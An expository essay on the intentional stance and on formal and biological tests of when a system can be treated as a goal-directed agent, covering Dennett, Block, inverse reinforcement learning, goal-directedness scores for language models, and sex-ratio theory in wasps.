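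A thermostat has a little organisation but is not complex. Dennett says the method works on it, since it will turn off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. But anyone who knows that the switch opens at 20 degrees can already predict this, so talk of belief adds nothing. Similarly, an electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. Thinking this way helped the electrician protect a water pump, but he could have said the same thing in terms of electrical resistance.

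*Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) describes a harder case from a physics laboratory. Tiny nickel spheres floating on water in an alternating magnetic field gather into chains that look like snakes. When a plastic bead joined one end of a chain, the chain swam about, picked up loose spheres and moved faster as it grew. A journalist wrote that it "acts hungry", and beim Graben thinks people will almost inevitably see it as a predator, even though physicists understand how it moves.

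But the chain swims erratically, so an observer who assumes that it is hungry can predict little except that it will collect the spheres it meets. The assumption would be much more useful if the chain reliably turned towards distant spheres and found ways around obstacles. Like the triangles in Heider and Simmel's film, the chain gives a strong impression of having a goal, but the strength of that impression doesn't indicate how well the goal predicts its behaviour.

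### What makes a pattern real

The beliefs and desires that the intentional stance attributes to a system may be just convenient fictions if the stance is only a shortcut for people who cannot do the physics. Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* that a description is more than a convenience when it captures a regularity more briefly than listing the details would.

Dennett's simplest example is a picture of 900 black and white dots, in ten rows of ninety. In each row, groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones, which produces five black bars. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The rule "ten black, ten white, and so on" is much shorter. If nine of the dots are the wrong colour, one can state the rule and list the exceptions. Each exception takes 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out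 one of 900 positions, so the exceptions add only 90 bits. By Dennett's criterion, the data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody has thought of that description.

A real pattern can also be very noisy. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the 225 exceptions at 10 bits each takes 2,250 bits, more than listing every dot. But a more efficient code can specify the exceptions in about 730 bits, so the rule still saves some bits. When each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, the bars have disappeared and no code saves any bits on average.

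Dennett then turned to the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It consists of a grid of square cells, each on or off, that changes in steps. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on at the next step. Otherwise it will be off. Anyone who applies these rules can predict every future state of the grid without error.

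Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A group of five called a glider travels diagonally across the grid. In principle, one can build a computer out of gliders and similar groups and program it to play chess. Dennett cites an estimate that one construction containing a general-purpose computer would need about ten trillion cells. To predict the computer's next chess move from the rule, one would have to calculate the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. But somebody who knew how to read the cells as chess positions could make a good guess by looking for the best move.

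The physics of the grid is simple, complete and known to everyone, so this example shows that the chess description can be valuable even to people who know the underlying laws.

The key for reading cells as chess moves must not be too complicated, however. If the key could be arbitrarily complicated, one could match the successive states of a thunderstorm to the moves of a famous game and claim that the storm was playing chess. Such a key would be at least as long as the game and would not help anyone predict the next move. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes addressing this problem by asking how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. When the pattern fits well, a short program can compute the interpretation.

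Even so, a description's brevity shows only that it has captured something in the behaviour. The black bars are a real pattern but have no beliefs, so calling the chess computer's pattern "belief" requires a further argument about what belief is.

### Why not always prefer chemistry?

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) asks why we should ever explain an animal's behaviour by its thoughts and wants when a chemical explanation would rest on deeper, wider and more precise principles. One possible answer is that chemistry cannot explain some movements, but Bennett says nobody now believes this. Another is that we often do not know the chemistry, which is true but would make the intentional explanation a stopgap. A third is that people may look at an animal however they please, without justifying it. Bennett thinks Dennett often sounds as if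 he means this, and that this is why Dennett ends up attributing beliefs to thermostats.

Bennett's own answer is that intentional explanations bring together events that chemistry would leave separate. A hungry fox may dig, stalk or wait beside a burrow, depending on what it sees and smells. Each episode has a chemical explanation, but no single chemical explanation covers all of the fox's food-seeking and nothing else. Someone who knows that the fox wants food can predict that it will go after a rabbit somehow, without knowing which movements it will make. (Bennett turns this into a test for genuine attributions of thought, which he calls the *unity condition*.)

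This is a better defence than the appeal to ignorance, because it would still hold if we knew all the chemistry. It also explains why talking about a thermostat's beliefs seems pointless, since one simple physical account already covers everything the thermostat does.

But an intentional explanation leaves out how the fox manages to be rational, and Dennett agrees that this is a serious gap. He was willing to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. The prediction is safe, but it doesn't explain how mathematicians do arithmetic, and it would be just as safe about any Martians who could talk to us. Dennett compares such explanations to loans. A scientist who says that one part of the brain sends a message to another has assumed that something in the brain is intelligent enough to understand it, and she must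 eventually explain that understanding by mechanisms that need no intelligence.

### Whether belief depends on the observer

Dennett wrote in 1971 that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. This seems to make belief depend on the observer. The chess computer might have beliefs relative to its opponent but not relative to a good enough physicist, and the same might then be true of people.

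Dennett illustrated the objection by imagining Martians who can predict the stock market days in advance from the movements of subatomic particles, without thinking of brokers as wanting anything. He replied, in a passage that beim Graben quotes, that the Martians would still be missing "something perfectly objective", the patterns in human behaviour that one can describe only from the intentional stance.

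A chess computer can announce the same move by printing it, lighting up a square or moving a mechanical arm. The Martians could predict each of these events, but unless they recognised them as the same move, they would not see why the same reply is best in every case. An observer has to take the intentional stance to notice this pattern, but she does not create it by doing so, and the stance does not work on everything. Dennett contrasts it with astrology, because nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns that astrology's followers think they see everywhere.

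Dennett leaves the observer some choice of interpretation. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who predict the behaviour of a woman called Ella by attributing somewhat different beliefs and desires to her. Both predict well for many years, but they sometimes disagree, even about whether she will kill herself. Each is sometimes right when the other is wrong, and neither can find a way to use these cases to improve. Dennett holds that there may then be no deeper fact about which set of beliefs is really Ella's. Not every interpretation is acceptable, however. If Jones has to keep inventing excuses, such as that Ella mistook the bullets in a gun for foil-wrapped chocolates, he is wrong about her.

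The charge of observer-dependence is therefore partly correct. Whether a system's behaviour contains a pattern of this kind is a matter of fact, but the facts may sometimes fit more than one pattern equally well. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor, who thought that beliefs must correspond to definite structures in the brain, could not accept this indeterminacy. Bennett accepts it but advises Dennett to drop the word "stance", because it makes him sound less committed to the facts than he is.

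### The machine that looks up its answers

In *True Believers*, Dennett recommended the intentional stance as a method and also claimed that anything is a believer in the fullest sense if the stance reliably predicts a great deal of its behaviour. A machine that behaved intelligently with nothing intelligent inside it would be a problem for this claim.

The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* to argue against the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines, and so on. It would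 talk sensibly for the whole hour, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

No one could build the machine. Block considers a rough estimate of 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences. At a hundred sentences an hour, that allows 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Smaller versions do exist in chess programs, which can look up a perfect move in a table for endings with seven pieces or fewer.

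Dennett objected that an intelligent system must produce sensible replies without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block answered that this concedes his main point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thought the condition was unclear. It could require a system only to postpone this growth for long enough, in which case a cleverly compressed table might count as intelligent, or to avoid it altogether, in which case human beings might not count as intelligent.

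Block's machine shows that successfully predicting a system by treating it as intentional does not guarantee that the system itself is intelligent. The intentional stance still works for prediction here. The easiest way to predict the machine's replies would be to ask what Aunt Bertha would say, just as someone playing against an endgame table should expect the best move. The pattern in the replies is real, but it comes from the programmers.

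A machine that stored an answer for every situation would be impossibly large. A device that fits in a room and copes with an enormous variety of new situations must therefore work out many of its answers. Its success is good evidence of organised processing inside, though not of what kind.

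## Testing whether a goal fits a system's behaviour

Dennett's intentional stance does not include an exact test of when a system acts as if it wanted something. Several researchers have since tried to supply one by defining goals, beliefs and behaviour mathematically. They study *as-if agents*, systems that behave as a rational agent with certain goals and beliefs would, whether or not they actually have goals or beliefs. People who disagree about whether a thermostat really wants a warm room can still agree on whether it is an as-if agent.

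### A goal as an imagined environment

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine a theorist studying a robot that somebody else built, for a purpose she may not know. She begins by describing its behaviour without describing its internal workings. At each time step, the robot produces an action and receives a sensor reading. Its behaviour is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions and readings. McGregor and colleagues assume that the theorist knows the whole rule, including what the robot would do after readings it will never receive, which is far more than anyone could learn by watching it once.

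She then imagines an environment, a rule of the opposite kind that takes in actions and returns sensor readings. The environment also has a success signal, which may come on at any step and which the robot cannot detect. The environment's responses to actions represent what the robot believes about the world, and the success signal represents what the robot wants. The imagined environment need not resemble the robot's real surroundings, because the robot may have false beliefs.

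Finally, the theorist asks whether any other behaviour would be more likely to succeed at least once in that environment. If none would, the robot's behaviour is optimal there, and she may attribute that combination of goal and beliefs to the robot.

One example is a thermostat that switches a heater on at 19 degrees or below, off at 21 or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. The theorist might imagine a room that warms by a degree a minute with the heater on and cools by a degree a minute with it off, with a small chance of success in every minute that the room is between 19 and 21 degrees. The thermostat keeps the room in that range, so its behaviour is optimal in this model, and the theorist may say that it wants a comfortable room and believes that the heater warms it.

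But she could also imagine a room where the heater cools the air and the thermostat succeeds only outside that range. There the thermostat would drive the temperature further and further from 20 degrees, which is again the best it could do. So she could also describe it as wanting an uncomfortable room and believing that heaters cool. Its behaviour alone cannot show which description is right, because changing the belief she attributes to it can compensate for changing the goal.

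### Every system passes

McGregor and colleagues show that every system passes this test. Suppose a goal is achieved at the next step with probability one half, whatever the system does. All behaviours are then equally good, and therefore optimal, so the theorist may attribute this goal to a stone or a thunderstorm as well as to a chess champion. The attribution is trivial because it rules out nothing that the system might do.

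Under a stricter test, the system's actual behaviour must be the only optimal one for the goal, so anyone who knew the goal could work out the behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove that such a goal exists exactly when the system is deterministic, meaning it always does the same thing after the same history.

The proof treats random and deterministic systems separately. Suppose a system sometimes turns left and sometimes turns right after the same history. Its chance of success is an average of the chances it would have if it always turned left or always turned right. That average can equal the best possible chance only if both of those chances do, so always turning left would be just as good, and the mixed behaviour is never uniquely optimal. For a deterministic system, the theorist can imagine an environment in which any departure from what the system does makes success impossible, so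 its actual behaviour is uniquely optimal. A clock, for example, would count as "trying" to move its hands exactly as it does.

The second result has an exception for agents with limited abilities. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) discusses a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. In a simple form, a driver has to leave the motorway at the second exit, but the exits look alike and he cannot remember whether he has passed one. If he always turns off, he leaves too early, and if he never does, he misses both exits. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he takes the second one a quarter of the time. No other rule that works without memory does as well, so random behaviour can be uniquely optimal for an agent with this limitation.

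These results undermine the hope of recognising agents just by finding a goal that fits them. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that attributing to a real system the belief that it must do exactly what it does would rarely help explain it, and that their framework does not yet identify which attributions are more useful. Dennett claimed that the intentional stance works much better on some systems than on others. Showing that the stance can be taken towards a system does not capture this difference, because it can be taken towards every system.

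### Beliefs that assume failure so far

If the robot has beliefs, they should change as it receives new readings. The standard way to revise beliefs is *Bayes' rule*, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of what has just happened if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to one. McGregor and colleagues prove that if an attribution is permissible now, it remains permissible after the theorist updates the robot's supposed beliefs by a variant of this rule. In the variant, she also assumes that success has not yet occurred, although the robot cannot know this and it may be false.

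They illustrate the oddity with an environment in which the robot has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at the first step. If it succeeds, it enters room X, where only action A can bring a second success. If it fails, it enters room Y, where only action B can bring success. The rooms look the same to the robot. Its goal is to succeed at least once, so a second success is worth nothing. Choosing A leaves its overall chance at 0.9, while choosing B raises it to 1. An optimal robot therefore acts as if it were certain to be in Y, even though, by the ordinary form of Bayes' rule, it is probably in X.

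McGregor and colleagues call this *value-laden filtering*, because the robot's apparent beliefs depend partly on its goal. The theorist can return to the ordinary rule by redescribing the environment so that success can occur only once. Both descriptions fit the behaviour, which is another reason not to treat an as-if agent as having a single set of beliefs.

### Beliefs in the machinery

One way to narrow the choice is to look inside the system. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022), an observer who knows how a machine works assigns a belief to each of its internal states. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world.) Each belief is a set of probabilities for the possible states of a hidden world. When an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the new belief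 must follow from the old one by Bayes' rule. The machine's output must also be the best action for its current belief, according to a reward the observer has chosen.

In Biehl and Virgo's example, the machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that a hidden variable has the value 1 rather than 2. If the number is 0 and the machine receives the input "1", the number moves to 0.25. In the world they attribute to the machine, that is exactly the probability somebody who had been certain of the value 2 should assign to the value 1 after the same input. The machine changes its output when the number reaches 0.1188, which is where the best action changes.

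Biehl and Virgo check that the beliefs are consistent but not that they are true, so the attributed world may be quite unlike the real one. They do not ask whether the interpretation helps anyone predict the machine. They also require exact updating by Bayes' rule, so a system that only approximates it fails their test.

Their requirement is weaker than it sounds, because a machine can meet it without reasoning. Block's look-up machine keeps its place in a list of conversations, and that place records everything either side has typed. An observer could assign to each place the beliefs that the conversation so far supports, and those beliefs would update correctly, even though the machine only looks up its replies.

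### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of description of a system by calculating how probable each is given the system's behaviour. A *device* description states which output follows which input. An *agent* description states a goal and assumes that the system usually acts in the best way to reach it.

Whether a system is better described by its goal or by its mechanism depends partly on which description is shorter. One could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but one would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws describe it better. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues contrast these with a neural network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network plays well by reacting to the position, without looking ahead. Describing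 its mechanism would require listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, but saying that it wants to win at go takes only a few words.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depends on the previous move and on what is directly in front of the triangle. In the agent descriptions, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. Agent and device start with equal probabilities. The odds below follow from the figures they report.

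| What the triangle did | Which description the odds favoured |
|---|---|
| Went in circles for 25 moves | Device, by over 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 moves to reach a balloon 36 moves away | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | Agent, by about 7 × 10^14 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 moves | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

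The result for switching depends on Orseau and colleagues' assumption that an agent can change its goal along the way. When they allowed only one goal for the whole journey, the device description did better, because the path was a very poor route to any single balloon.

When the triangle moved at random, the calculation gave a probability of 92 per cent that it was a device, but neither description predicted its moves well. Both did slightly worse than assigning a probability of one quarter to each of the four directions every time. The calculation compares only the descriptions that the observer has put into it, so it can give one of them a high probability even if both predict badly.

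McGregor and colleagues doubt that agents can be told apart from other things in this way, since any deterministic device is also optimal for some goal. Orseau and colleagues have a partial answer, because the general version of their method gives goals with longer descriptions a lower starting probability. The goal of doing exactly what the device does takes about as long to describe as the device itself, so the method doesn't favour it over the device description. It favours a goal only when the goal predicts the behaviour with a shorter description than the device's, much as in Dennett's criterion for a real pattern.

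### A walker meets a wall

A small calculation shows what sort of evidence favours a goal. A walker on a grid can move north, south, east or west, and has just made ten moves, all east. An observer gives the description "always east" a prior probability of 1/4 because the rule is so simple. She gives "heading for cell G", where G lies further along the same row, a prior of 1/100 because the walker might be heading for many other cells. Under each description, the expected move has a probability of 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 is divided equally among the other three directions.

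Both descriptions give each of the ten moves a probability of 0.9, so the moves don't favour either description. The odds remain 1/4 to 1/100, or 25 to 1 in favour of the fixed rule, and more moves east towards G would not change them.

Then a wall blocks the row. Only one shortest route to G remains, and it includes four moves that are not east, such as two north to get past the wall and two south to return to the row. The walker takes this route. Each of those four moves had a probability of 0.9 if the walker is heading for G, but only 0.1/3, or about 0.033, if it follows the fixed rule. Each one therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by 27, and all four multiply them by 27^4, or 531,441. Dividing by the rule's initial lead of 25 gives odds of about 21,000 to 1 in favour of the goal.

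An observer should look at how a system responds to obstacles, because a goal and a fixed rule often predict the same behaviour when nothing blocks the system.

The conclusion still depends on the priors. If the observer had given "heading for cell G" a prior probability of one in a million, the same detour would have raised the odds in favour of that goal to only about 2 to 1.

It depends even more on which rival descriptions she considers. Suppose she adds a third, "go east, and at a wall turn left and follow it round until back on the old row", with a prior of 1/50. If this rule produces the same detour, it gives every move a probability of 0.9, as the goal does, and its larger prior puts it ahead by 2 to 1. To separate them, she could build a wall with a shorter way round on the right. Orseau and colleagues found something similar when their triangle turned at each wall it met. A simple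 rule for turning described its path far better than any of the four goals, although a person might say that it wanted to avoid walls.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use this kind of response to define agency. They count a system as an agent if it would behave differently in response to a change in how its actions affect the world. If somebody altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it is not an agent by this definition. Its designers, however, would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. The same reasoning applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from numerical rewards, because they would adopt a new strategy only if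 someone retrained them.

### Many goals for one behaviour

An observer who is sure that a system is pursuing a goal may still be unable to tell which goal it is. Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* face this problem whenever they try to infer what reward an agent is trying to obtain from the way it behaves. The walker's ten moves east are consistent with heading for G, heading for the cell beyond G, or trying to get away from something in the west.

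*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that infinitely many rewards may fit the same behaviour in a given environment. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by ten, for instance, doesn't change what the agent should do. A reward that is the same for every action fits any behaviour, but it is as trivial as a success signal that ignores what the system does. The ambiguity is serious when two quite different rewards both make the observed behaviour optimal, because they may lead to different behaviour in another environment.

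An observer can therefore learn more by watching the agent in several environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observations in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. Their proof applies to agents that choose partly at random, so they sometimes take worse actions, but less often than better ones. The observer can then learn something about how much reward the agent loses by each mistake from how often it makes that mistake.

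This method requires the observer to know how the agent turns its goals into actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how wrong an assumption about this can be before it leads to faulty conclusions, and points out that no simple model fully captures how human behaviour reflects human preferences. For example, an observer who assumed that a beginner at chess always played the best move for her goals would have to conclude, if she lost her queen by mistake, that she had wanted to lose it.

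### Scoring goal-directedness

Other researchers choose a goal in advance and measure how strongly a system is directed towards it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a system by how well they can predict its behaviour by assuming that it is pursuing the goal, even if it is not good at achieving it. For each achievable level of success, they take the most random behaviour that reaches that level. The score depends on how well the best match among these predicts what the system does. A mouse that wanders through a maze at random scores lowest for the goal of reaching some cheese, and a mouse that always takes the single best turn scores highest.

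Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can be objective. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for reaching it, so wandering at random counts as optimal. This is the trivial attribution again. The score already deals with it, as they partly concede, because a system scores zero for a goal it cannot affect.

A harder problem is deciding how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a wide margin. An experimenter can distinguish some of these goals by replacing the cheese with bread, but there will always be finer distinctions that she has not tested. Other agents make a goal even harder to infer. If one of two competing mice moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of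 smell, or it may be bluffing.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but it does not make the score arbitrary. In the walker example, the observer chose the descriptions and the priors, but the score also depended on what the walker did at the wall, which she did not control.

Scores based on performance also mix up what a system is trying to do with what it is able to do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a system's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. A score of 0 means the system does no better than random choice, and 1 means it does as well as its abilities allow. Suppose a system builds towers that average 17.4 centimetres high, when random choices would average 15 and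 full use of its abilities would produce 18. Its score is (17.4 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 0.8.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Newer models have since replaced all eight. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. The researchers had separately tested how accurately each model could measure a block when that was its only task.

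Most models fell short of a full score. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. On a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements. It built its towers anyway, and they were not the best possible. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not close the gap.

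The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable trait. The score also differed from plain performance, since two models scored very highly on a task that neither could do perfectly. But a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has weak goals. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained the models to give short answers or to finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing one of those goals instead.

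Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined both the behaviour and the internal workings of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. They asked it to find its way to a goal square on grids with walls. Its moves were optimal 97 per cent of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79 per cent on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was responding to the position of the goal and not to an accidental feature of the layout.

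When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. But when there was a key and no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of attempts, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. "Reach the goal square" therefore describes the model's behaviour well, but "reach the goal square, with some liking for keys" fits slightly better, the kind of fine distinction that worries Rajcic and Søgaard.

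A wrong move can also come from a false belief. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues trained a second, smaller network to reconstruct the grid from the language model's internal activity. They treated the reconstruction as what the model believed about the grid and worked out the best moves on it. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many of the mistakes came from inaccurate beliefs about the grid rather than the lack of a goal.

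Some of those matches must be luck, since on an open grid two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, so the reconstruction misses some of the information the model has about the grid. And when Arghal and colleagues altered the activity in single layers of the model, at the kind of position where they had read the maps, its moves did not change. The maps may therefore be readable from the model's activity without guiding what it does.

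## Treating evolved organisms as agents

The tests in the previous section involve observing a system's behaviour and then looking for a goal that fits it. Evolutionary biologists often work in the other direction. They assume that an organism's goal is to maximise its fitness, work out what it would do to achieve that goal, and compare this with what it actually does. For example, a biologist might calculate how much food a starling should collect on each trip to bring its nestlings the most food per hour, then check how much real starlings carry. The method doesn't require starlings to understand fitness. It can work because starlings whose habits came close to the best answer left more descendants than those whose habits did not.

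In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha calls this *agential thinking* and distinguishes two types. In type 1, the agent is something that has evolved, usually an organism. In his review of the book, Robert Wilson picks out the example of a cactus, which biologists can treat as an agent trying to survive, with its spines as part of its strategy against grazing animals. In type 2, the agent is natural selection itself, as when people say that Mother Nature gave the cactus its spines. Okasha thinks type 1 is often justified and type 2 tends to mislead. The rest of this section concerns type 1.

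### How many sons should a wasp have?

In most species about half the offspring are male. The usual explanation is that every animal has one father and one mother, so if males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female, and parents who produce extra sons have more grandchildren. In 1967 the biologist William Hamilton explained why some insects and mites produce far more daughters than sons. Their young mate where they hatch, before the females leave, so a mother's sons compete for mates mainly with one another, which Hamilton called *local mate competition*.

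Suppose two mothers lay 100 eggs each on the same patch. The sons mate there and die, and the daughters leave to lay eggs elsewhere. A mother's success is then the number of her daughters plus the number of females that her sons fertilise. If both mothers lay 25 sons and 75 daughters, each scores 150, with 75 from her daughters and 75 from her sons' matings. If one of them switches to 35 sons, she has 65 daughters and her sons fertilise 35/60 of the 140 females on the patch, so her total falls to about 147. If she switches to 15 sons, it falls to 145. Neither mother can raise her total by changing her number of sons while the other lays 25.

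For *n* mothers, let *x* be one mother's proportion of sons and *s* the proportion that each of the others produces. Her score per egg is

(1 − x) + [x / (x + (n − 1)s)] × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − s)].

The first term counts her daughters, and the rest is her sons' share of all the females on the patch. Differentiating with respect to *x*, setting the result to zero and putting *x* equal to *s* gives the proportion of sons from which no mother would gain by departing alone. This proportion is (n − 1)/2n, which is 0.25 for two mothers and 0.45 for ten, and approaches one half as the number of mothers grows. For a single mother it is zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise their sisters.

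The parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* suits this model well because it lays its eggs in fly pupae and its males cannot fly. More than a decade after Hamilton's prediction, John Werren found that only about one in ten of a lone female's offspring were sons, and the proportion rose towards half as more females shared the hosts.

The formula needs a correction for wasps, because a son develops from an unfertilised egg and gets all his genes from his mother. A daughter also has a father, and if he was her mother's brother, he carried many of the same genes as her mother. Inbreeding therefore makes a mother more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons, which favours producing more daughters. The corrected proportion of sons is (n − 1)(2n − 1)/[n(4n − 1)], or about 0.21 for two mothers and 0.44 for ten. Allen Herre's work on fig wasps in Panama supported the correction by showing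 that, with the same number of mothers in a fig, species with a history of more inbreeding produced fewer sons.

A wasp responds to cues, such as whether another female has already laid eggs in the host, and does none of this algebra. Asking what she would do if she wanted as many descendants as possible gives a good first estimate of 0.25, but a biologist has to know how wasps inherit their genes to correct it to 0.21.

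### What would justify the assumption

One successful prediction does not show that organisms in general behave as if they were maximising fitness. Biologists who want a general justification usually begin with an equation that George Price published in 1970. It divides the change in the average value of a trait, *z*, over one generation into two parts:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄.

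Here *w* is an individual's number of offspring, w̄ is the average of *w*, and Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and its offspring's average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. E is the average over all parents.

In an example population of four animals, each has one light-sensitive hollow. Two animals have hollows 1 millimetre deep and leave one offspring each. The other two have hollows 3 millimetres deep and leave three each. The average depth is 2 millimetres, the average number of offspring is 2, and the covariance between depth and offspring number is 1, so the first part of the equation is 1/2, or 0.5. If offspring have hollows exactly as deep as their parents', the average depth rises to 2.5 millimetres. If every offspring's hollow is 0.2 millimetres shallower than its parent's, the second part is −0.2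 and the average rises only to 2.3 millimetres.

Price's equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for every population, even one going extinct, and cannot by itself show that selection produces organisms that are good at anything. But if *z* is fitness, the first part becomes the variance in fitness divided by average fitness, which is never negative. This is close to what the statistician R. A. Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. Selection therefore raises average fitness whenever fitness varies, though the second part of the equation may lower it again.

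Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant are fitter than people with two copies or none. When two people with one copy each have children, on average only half of the children have one copy. Selection therefore cannot produce a population in which everybody has the fittest combination.

Selection can even reduce average success, as it does in the wasps. If both mothers laid only five sons, and those sons could fertilise every female on the patch, each mother would score 190 instead of 150. But if one mother then switched to 25 sons, she would score about 217, so selection would favour laying more sons until both were back at 150. At that point, each mother would be doing the best she could given what the other did.

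Alan Grafen's *formal Darwinism* project tries to state precisely when biologists may describe organisms as maximisers. He imagines each organism choosing from a set of feasible phenotypes (bodies and behaviours) to make some quantity as large as possible. Using Price's equation, he proves that every organism has found the best solution if and only if selection changes no gene frequencies and no feasible new variant could spread. When relatives affect one another's reproduction, the quantity to maximise has to be *inclusive fitness*, which counts an organism's effects on its own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related.

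Grafen's links describe a population that has already reached the best solution. They do not prove that populations tend to get there, and the sickle-cell case shows one way genetics can prevent it. Okasha reviews several attempts at a general proof and concludes that they all need assumptions that do not always hold. Biologists therefore have to find out by observation whether organisms are close to maximising fitness.

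The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, replies that this misses the point of Fisher's theorem. He argues that the theorem identifies the individual organism as the agent and fitness as its goal, without implying that the organism achieves that goal. Biologists need to know both the agent and the goal before they can calculate an optimum, because a trait can be optimal only relative to an agent's goal. They can then use the optimum to make predictions without believing that any trait has reached it. Veit (2021) reports in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* that Okasha retorted that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher.

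Gardner is right that the choice of agent matters. If a pair of wasp mothers were a single agent, they should lay only a few sons between them, however many eggs each contributed. If each mother is an agent, the proportion of sons should rise as more mothers arrive, which is what Werren found. But observations of the wasps' broods settled which choice was right, which supports Okasha's view that the justification for treating something as an agent has to be empirical.

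### When a body has more than one purpose

Okasha holds that an organism can be treated as an agent only if it has *unity of purpose*. Its traits must have evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its fitness, so that they work together. People make a similar assumption when they explain a friend's behaviour by her reasons, which would be hard to do if different parts of her body pursued different goals.

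Most genes in a body meet this condition because they have the same route into the next generation. A gene present in one copy normally reaches half of an animal's offspring, so it usually spreads only by helping the animal to have more of them. In house mice, however, a group of linked genes called the *t* haplotype disables the sperm that do not carry it, and so reaches 90 per cent or more of a male carrier's offspring. Biologists call this *meiotic drive*. If the *t* haplotype reduced a male's offspring from ten to eight, it would still reach about seven of them, while an ordinary gene would have reached only five of the original ten. It can therefore spread while harming its carriers, and males with two copies are sterile if they survive at all. Treating the mouse as an agent does not explain why half its sperm are disabled, because this does not serve the mouse's own reproduction.

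Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have a few genes of their own. Flowering plants usually pass these genes on through seeds and not through pollen, so pollen is useless to the genes. In some species that normally produce both pollen and seeds, the mitochondrial genes prevent the plant from making pollen. Okasha points out that this male sterility makes no sense as a goal of the plant but makes sense as a goal of its mitochondrial genes.

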